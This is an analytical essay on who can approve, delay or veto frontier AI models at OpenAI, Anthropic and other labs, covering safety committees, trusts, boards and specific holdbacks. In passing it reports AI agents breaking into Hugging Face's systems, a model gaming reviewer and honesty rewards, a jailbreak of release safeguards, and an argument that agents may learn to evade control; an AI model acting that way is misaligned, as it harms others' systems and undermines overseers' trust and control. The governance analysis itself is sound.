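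The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. But under the framework, the committee gets its reports and information from leadership itself. At Anthropic, the board and the trust receive the Risk Report and the internal criticism of it, but only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report.

The two companies also differ on who can loosen the rules. At Anthropic, the board must approve any change to the policy. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject as usual. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its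 safeguards, and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI does not list board approval among these conditions, whereas Anthropic requires approval from both the board and the trust when a similar argument plays a major role in a decision.

### New powers over training

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) described the plan as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which does not mention the SAG. Two weeks later, when OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, it was still relying on the April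 2025 framework, so the planned revision had not yet changed the SAG's formal position.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was giving staff new powers outside the framework. Its monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, and they do not have to ask the chief executive first. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because safety staff who want to delay a release have to persuade the chief executive that the danger is serious enough to justify it.

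OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a larger change. It argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The goal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power.

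*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language article by 卜 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure as follows. A member of another team must first look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk independently and present both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case directly, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

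On paper, this veto is a much stronger power than any the SAG has, because one safety executive can stop a run that everyone else supports. It is less clear how firmly the veto applies, since 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) presents it as a recommendation that each reviewer should have one. Both Chinese reports add that OpenAI has begun to put the guidelines into practice and expects them to change. Neither describes anyone using the veto or explains whether the chief executive could overrule it. The veto also applies only to training, and the chief executive still makes the final decision on release.

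The value of a veto will depend partly on whom the head of safety works for. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, who wrote in a memo on the change that "release cycles have come down greatly". The merger could help safety staff influence a model while researchers are still designing it. But a head of safety in that position would have to veto a run that her superiors want, and they may decide her pay and promotion.

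The SAG's sources of information may have changed too. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI disputed the report. If it is accurate, outsiders and colleagues can more easily tell who is responsible for each risk, but no single team assesses them all. The SAG would then have to combine the separate assessments itself and notice any risk that no owner covered.

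### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers' 2025 frameworks describe these roles in much less detail. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version assigns approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities.) These councils approve the plan for a model that reaches a warning threshold, so they have more formal authority than a purely advisory group. The framework does not specify who sits on them or what happens if they disagree.

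Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from specialists in other fields when needed. A leadership team can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Under Microsoft's framework from the same month, the assessment and a recommendation go to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Microsoft also subjects the process to internal audit and board oversight. In its August 2025 framework, xAI makes staff called "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, but gives little indication of who approves a release.

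| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who appoints the safety officer or group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts, with written criticism from colleagues | Chief executive and RSO together; also the board and trust if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | No procedure given | Not specified |
| OpenAI, releases (April 2025) | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | Chief executive or a designated person |
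| OpenAI, training runs (September 2026 guidelines) | Training team, answered by a dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Corporate governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
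| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | General board oversight | Not specified |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's group looks unusually weak in the table partly because OpenAI is unusually explicit about its rules. It states in writing that the chief executive appoints the advisers and can ignore them. Chief executives may have the same powers at companies whose entries are blank. Criticizing only OpenAI for this will encourage other companies to stay vague.

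### What the law and outside reviewers ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The law does not require a safety officer, a committee or a veto. But a company that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which adds to c, the cost of an override.

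The addition may be small. A million dollars is trivial compared with the revenue from a major model. OpenAI's framework also lets the chief executive reject the SAG's advice, so an override would not necessarily violate it. And a law that holds companies to their own rules gives them a reason to make those rules more permissive.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about roles. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing how the company handles severe risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and giving the board or a similar body assurance that the arrangements work. They must spread these tasks across the board, executives and operational teams, and give the people involved adequate staff, information and computing power. The code lets each company choose whether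 to give any of them a veto.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how a company can meet such requirements without giving safety staff more authority. It makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. The SAG's recommendations inform a written justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, which must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the rules on who approves a deployment, and under those rules the SAG only advises.

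In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The assessment covered governance as well as identifying, analysing and treating risks. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only 52%. Scores like these help find gaps, such as the lack of an internal auditor. But they measure what a company has written, and Meyer and Rowan would expect some companies to respond by adding committees that change nothing.

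Internal audit, which Jonas Schuett argued for in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), is one proposed way to check whether the written arrangements work. Internal auditors examine whether the company's risk management is effective and report to the board instead of to senior managers. They do not approve models. At OpenAI, an auditor could compare the SAG's recommendations with what leadership did and tell the board about every difference. Schuett acknowledges that audit creates friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious because experts still disagree about how to test a model.

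Anthropic has adopted part of the idea by commissioning a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review covers only procedure, so it could confirm that the RSO approved a Risk Report but not that the approval was right.

### Can appointees check the person who appoints them?

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement object that advisers appointed by the chief executive cannot check the chief executive. Because SAG members serve short terms, the chief executive can replace a troublesome member by waiting up to a year and choosing somebody else, which avoids a dismissal that might attract attention. Members who want to stay have a reason to save their objections for the most serious cases, and may wait too long to raise them.

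Advisers can change a chief executive's mind even when they owe that person their jobs. Most company advisers are in this position, including finance directors and lawyers, and they still have influence. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) approves the threat models and interprets the tests, so it will often know more about the risks than the chief executive does, which gives it real authority. Its influence is weaker when the chief executive understands the danger but disagrees about how much it matters, and has a great deal of revenue at stake.

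Defenders reply that one accountable decision-maker is better than a veto spread among many people. With several vetoes, each person may assume that another will catch the problem, and a company may find it hard to get anything approved. Suppose that three leaders can each veto a run, and that each would notice a serious flaw half the time. If they judge independently, at least one will object to a seriously flawed run 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But if each would also wrongly stop a sound run 10% of the time, together they will stop 27% of sound runs (1 − 0.9³). If all three rely on the same briefing, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so the extra vetoes will help less. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible response to this problem, since it gives the reviewers a second account of the evidence.

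Whether 27% is too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A mistaken pause might delay training by weeks, while a missed flaw could let an agent attack another company's systems. For the most dangerous models, then, the case for several vetoes is stronger than the defenders concede, but it is weaker for routine updates.

The defence of a single decision-maker also depends on others being able to find out who decided and what advice that person rejected. At present, it can be hard to find out even who decided. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra over its cyber capabilities in August 2026, The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made the decision. Two changes would help without giving the SAG a veto. The group could send its recommendation to the board's safety committee and the chief executive at the same time, and removing a member or declining to reappoint one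 could require the board's consent.

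## What can boards, safety committees and trusts decide, and have they used it?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board of directors and another body meant to give safety more weight. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of its nonprofit's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the company's directors and reviews some of its risk decisions. The members of these bodies do not test models, but they are the only people inside the company a safety officer can appeal to after losing an argument with the chief executive.

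### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Investors had no vote on who ran the company, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four of them could dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval.

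On 17 November, the other four directors removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend, the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

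On 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter calling on the board to resign and bring Altman back. The signatories threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which they said had promised all of them jobs. About 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed at first, and more than 700 soon had. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. On 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Most of the directors who had removed him left, but D'Angelo stayed. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to the employee revolt and pressure from investors, but adds that people still dispute exactly what happened inside the boardroom.

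The evidence is mixed on whether a safety-minded board lost to commercial interests, as many people remember the episode. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Shear had also said that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

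Toner later said, in May 2024, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

These accounts are compatible, because directors who cannot believe the chief executive cannot supervise safety, even if they have no complaint about a particular model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had full formal authority but little information of its own, and it had come to distrust the chief executive, who supplied most of what it knew. The case is poor evidence of what a board would do about a dangerous model, because no model was in dispute, but it is better evidence of what happens when staff reject a board's most drastic decision.

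### Why a valid legal power failed

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, so a lack of legal authority does not explain their failure. Their right to choose a chief executive did not let them stop the people who made the company valuable from leaving. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed work fairly quickly.

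Microsoft's offer also made the threat to leave much more credible. An employee who moved with 700 others, to the same boss and similar work, would give up far less than one who resigned alone and lost a salary, colleagues and perhaps unsold shares. Signing the letter committed staff to little, because nobody would have to move if it succeeded. Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back too, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed if he stayed away.

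The rival explanation, which WilmerHale's findings also support, is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors also gave staff almost no reasons for removing him, and their first choice of interim chief executive turned out to want him back. A board with written findings, a willing successor and an understanding with Microsoft might have kept enough of the staff to carry on.

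If the directors lost because they blundered, OpenAI needed more experienced ones, but if any board would have lost, the company needed a different kind of check. A single case cannot settle which explanation is right, but some of the blunders seem to have resulted from the board's weak position. The directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to rally opposition as soon as he heard of it, and the following four days suggest they were right that he could. Bad preparation probably made the defeat faster and more complete, but even a careful board would have depended on employees who trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors.

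Dismissing a chief executive is a clumsy response to a safety dispute. It threatens everyone's jobs, shares and working relationships, and so unites people who might have disagreed about the underlying risk. Delaying one model for two months leaves all of these intact, so far fewer people have a reason to revolt and a board should find the decision easier to enforce. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee eventually received the power to delay a release.

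### How the Safety and Security Committee became independent

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. The committee could make recommendations to the full board and had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. OpenAI (2024) listed its first members as four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and alignment science. Altman would therefore help to assess decisions he had made.

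After its review, the committee recommended a more independent structure, which the company adopted that September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member.

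The committee's strongest powers came from outside the company. OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, and its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. She opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that lawyers for Delaware and California argued that the public mission had to survive the restructuring. A spokesperson for Jennings told the Inquirer that states seldom intervene like this.

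Jennings announced in October 2025 that she would not object to a revised plan, in return for several commitments set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC remains part of the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but he can observe all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

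| Date | Chair | Is the chief executive a member? | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor | Yes | Can make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Zico Kolter | No | Can delay it, along with the full board, until safety concerns are addressed |
| October 2025 | Zico Kolter | No | Can require safeguards or halt it, even if the company's risk thresholds permit it |

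The last power in the table is considerable because it does not depend on the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, which defines in advance which dangers count and how severe they must be. The committee can agree with a product team that a model falls below every threshold and still refuse the release. It could do so because of a danger that nobody had thought of when the company wrote the framework, or because it suspected that the tests were too weak.

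The commitments also make the committee harder to abolish or ignore. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. In the earlier simplified model of a promise not to override safety staff, this raises c, the downside of an override, because the attorney general, who has a legal interest in the matter, would find out. Notice gives her a chance to object to a change but does not by itself let her block it.

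### Does the committee have the final say?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership decides whether to release a model, the SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The Delaware commitments could be read as giving the SSC the final say on every release, but they are consistent with the framework if leadership's approval stands unless the committee intervenes.

The committee's power to stop a release is weaker than a rule that it must approve each one, because the launch goes ahead if the committee is absent, undecided or too late. Its members are part-time directors with other jobs, while the company prepares releases with a large full-time staff. They would need to hear of a problem early, understand it, and agree to stop a release that the chief executive had already approved.

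These bodies also need good information. In 2024, OpenAI said that company leadership would brief its safety committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that committee members would regularly meet representatives of the safety and security teams. The meetings matter because leadership has an interest in making its own decisions look good. An evaluator who disagrees with the chief executive could tell a director at one of these meetings, if no executives are in the room and the evaluator trusts the director to be discreet.

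The power to halt also has a gap during training. The Delaware commitments let the committee oversee both how OpenAI develops models and how it deploys them, but explicitly allow it to halt only releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were in internal training and tests, so there was no proposed release to halt. The committee could perhaps have required safeguards during training, but only by relying on the vaguer part of its mandate. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines partly address this by letting the committee see the safety case for a training run.

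There is little public evidence of how the committee has used its powers. In its 2024 update, OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, a reasoning model, but did not mention any resulting change. The clearest result it reported was the committee's own reorganisation, which removed the chief executive from its membership but did not affect a model. OpenAI did not say who decided to slow work on Astra in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the committee played a part.

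This silence does not show that the committee is ceremonial, since leadership may fix problems before Kolter can ask about them. OpenAI could settle much of the question, without revealing technical secrets, by publishing how many releases the committee has reviewed and how many it delayed or attached conditions to.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He is an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and helped develop training models on human feedback. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

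In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains that he took the post because of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these are subjective estimates. He argues that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that the resulting feedback could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also argues that developers train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to evade human control and hide what they have done. Faster progress would make this problem harder to solve and leave less time for it.

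Christiano does not believe the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks a single developer can still do a lot by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He says his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asks people to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

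His arrival probably makes the committee stronger, even though its written powers are the same. He can read an evaluation and see what it failed to test, so he depends less than most directors on leadership's summary. His reputation also gives him some influence. If he resigned and said the committee could not do its job, many researchers and officials would believe him, and OpenAI's leaders know this. Publishing his estimates at the start has made it harder for him to stay on quietly if nothing improves.

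The appointment also benefits OpenAI, because having a well-known pessimist on its safety committee makes it look serious about safety. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to value the appointment for that reason alone. Christiano has asked people to judge OpenAI by its results, which is a sensible answer, but outsiders can do that only if the company publishes more about what the committee does.

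### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

OpenAI's committee can act on a release directly, while Anthropic's trust acts mostly through the directors it elects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, created a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. In its first public account of the trust, Anthropic described five members with no financial stake in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of the board.

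The public benefit form protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the mission. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who thinks Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. He says a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. The trust is meant to make such a refusal more likely by choosing directors who do not owe their seats to investors.

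The trust was slow to appoint directors. It chose its first, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. Critics complained that it had filled only one seat when it could have filled three of five. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in early 2026, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen him. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. The board had seven members, so the trust must have chosen four of them, including Liddell.

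That majority lasted about a month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the company's legal documents, points out that Kreps resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. So if the trust's three directors had voted against a launch and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have approved it.

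Even with every seat filled, the trust's four directors on a board of seven have no votes to spare. Suppose the three other directors all favour a launch, and each of the trust's four would vote to stop it with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all four will vote to stop it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). These numbers are invented, and real directors talk to each other, but the example illustrates why electing a majority of the board may give the trust less control than it appears to. The trust can remove directors it has elected, which gives it some influence after a vote it dislikes, but by then the model might already be on sale.

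Directors chosen by the trust also have legal duties to shareholders. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, cited these duties when explaining why the events at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. To critics, this sounded like an admission that the board is a weak check, since it could not dismiss the chief executive at shareholders' expense. The critics may be too pessimistic about the law. A public benefit corporation's directors could probably defend such a dismissal if they had properly weighed shareholders' interests and concluded that the public interest outweighed them. But directors who expect a lawsuit may hesitate even if they would win.

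### What the trust can do about a model

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque trust that can block important decisions. This is true only in a limited sense, since Anthropic's stock market filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and loops suggests this is so they can act through their directors.

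The trust's direct powers over risk decisions come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trust does not approve Risk Reports and receives them only after the decision, except when Anthropic relies heavily on competitors' risks. The board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but does not need its agreement.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust three new powers in version 3.2 of the policy. The trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and is entitled to regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards.

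The right to request a review may be the most useful of these. It requires neither a board vote nor proof that anybody has broken a rule. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. The trust can therefore get a second opinion from people who know more about AI than the trustees do. The trust also approves the reviewers, so it can stop the company from choosing a friendly one. The main limitation is that the review need not finish before Anthropic acts. The company says it will try to move towards completing reviews before the board and the trust consider a report.

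The board receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible policy breaches, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach at least one director. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, says that the board has set up a safety and risk committee, whose members were then Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both, so its appointees hold the seats closest to decisions about safety. Neither is an AI researcher, and a committee of two has little time to examine a technical report of several hundred pages.

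### Who oversees the trustees?

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with the company. Of the five founding members, only the chair, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July; and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty because the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined in January, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

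There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with the company, and Anthropic had good reasons to want someone with his background. But a trustee who might later work for Anthropic has a reason not to antagonise its executives. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would remove most of the problem, though it would deter some candidates.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports this view, since the trustees know about health, defence, economics and physics, and none is known for work on aligning AI systems. Anthropic's answer is that AI will affect far more than technology. When it appointed Cuéllar, Anthropic (2026) cited the implications for global health, international security and society as a whole. Anthropic called the trust a check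 on how it develops and deploys AI, and when Bernanke was appointed, it stressed that trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits and are paid only for their time and service.

A trust that elects directors needs people who can judge character and withstand pressure, and a former central banker has had plenty of practice at both. Reviewing Risk Reports takes different skills. A trustee who cannot tell a weak evaluation from a strong one has to trust the company's summary or know when to ask for an outside review. One or two experienced safety researchers on the trust would help, and the vacant seat was an obvious opportunity to add one.

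Anthropic's shareholders may be able to take the trust's powers away. The trust's original design included a failsafe that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the company did not say how large. loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026.

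Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a new structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share that carries no right to profits, so they can elect the directors whom the trust does not. Another class of shares gives other employees a vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic argues that the founders are especially well suited to protect its mission, and that it needs flexibility in case circumstances change.

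The trust is therefore better protected against investors than against the people who run the company. This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is shareholders who want faster profits, but it gives less protection if the founders become too optimistic about a model or decide they must release it because a competitor is about to release its own. Ortutay quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. At that point, the founders' money, reputations and beliefs about the race may all give them reasons to go ahead.

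At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. A similar alliance at Anthropic may be able to defeat the trust by voting. A vote would be more orderly, and perhaps fairer, since the employees include many safety staff who could refuse to join the alliance. But trustees who want to resist the founders would need to persuade the workforce. They would have to be better known to employees than OpenAI's directors were, and more willing to explain themselves.

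So far, the trust's public record consists mainly of appointments. When Anthropic announced new trustees in January and July 2026, it praised the directors the trust had chosen and the advice it gives, but did not mention any decision the trust had changed. The trustees could create a clearer record by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report on a model the company is eager to release, and publishing what the company changed as a result.

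## When has a safety concern held back a model?

Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust has published an example of a release it stopped. Yet both companies have withheld or delayed models, mostly since 2025. They have explained some of these decisions, usually describing the danger and the new safeguards in detail but rarely naming the person who decided.

Companies held models back before they had safety frameworks. In 2019, OpenAI declined to release an early GPT model because it considered the model too dangerous (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying that the model needed more safety testing and that the company did not want to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. Anthropic had no Responsible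 Scaling Policy in 2022, so nothing in writing required its founders to wait, and they gave up a chance to release the first popular chatbot. Their decision is evidence that leaders will act on a worry they share, but it does not show whether staff could have persuaded leaders who disagreed.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 called for stronger barriers to misuse and for security that could withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

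Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but its policy required the higher level unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the relevant capability threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone who wanted to launch Opus 4 with the old safeguards, who would have had to show that it could not help somebody build a weapon. The policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan.

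There is no public sign that the launch slipped. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it began preparing ASL-3 for future models, although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it. It had outlined the planned safeguards in October 2024, including access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Much of the work was therefore under way before the rule applied. If nobody had persuaded the company to start early, it would have had to choose between delaying its flagship model and loosening the rule.

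Anthropic loosened one of its security commitments on 14 May, eight days before Opus 4 came out, by changing a footnote. The footnote had excused the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and the new version excused it from defending against any sophisticated insider. Anthropic called the revision minor. The timing suggests that the company could not meet the earlier wording by launch, or did not want to, though it has not said so. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post, complained that the company had also changed an earlier commitment. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word by calling ASL-3 a provisional step.

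Anthropic's rule explains the safeguards better than publicity does, because the company published it well before it had Opus 4 to promote. A new safety level is still good publicity, since it implies that a model is unusually powerful. The case shows that a formal requirement can change a release without anyone having to win an argument just before launch. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would have done if compliance had meant a long delay.

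### Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview off general sale

Staff first intervened over Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, while it was still in training. They noticed the model leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training to return to a version from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had taught them. Safety staff will probably win this kind of dispute fairly often, because three days is a small loss and a model that games its rewards is also a worse product.

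Anthropic's decision not to put the model on general sale, announced on 7 April, was far more expensive. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

A safety officer who relied only on the formal risk assessment would have had no grounds for withholding the model. Anthropic had assessed it against four dangers in its policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and automated research. Cyberattacks were not among them. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development even when the policy did not require it. The company said that questions from readers had prompted the change and that the previous version already allowed such pauses.

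The people who tested the model's hacking ability supplied the evidence, but Anthropic does not say in its account who weighed that evidence against the lost sales. The RSO's documented task was the narrower one of updating the risk analysis. Kaplan or another founder may have settled the question, but if so, they used their general influence over the company.

Anthropic had no model of this class on general sale for nine weeks, until it released Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards on 9 June. It has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost during that time.

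A shortage of computing power could also explain the small customer list, since a large model is expensive to run, but not why Anthropic restricted those customers to defensive work or added cyber safeguards before selling a similar model to everyone. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention and the partners included some of the largest technology companies. Safety was probably the main reason for the decision, though the other benefits may have made it easier to accept.

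A government can hold back a model more abruptly. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using them, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic said researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which its staff had judged good enough for release. The company spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and others. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so the people who understood the model best could not respond to it at first.

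### Training and testing stop in 2026

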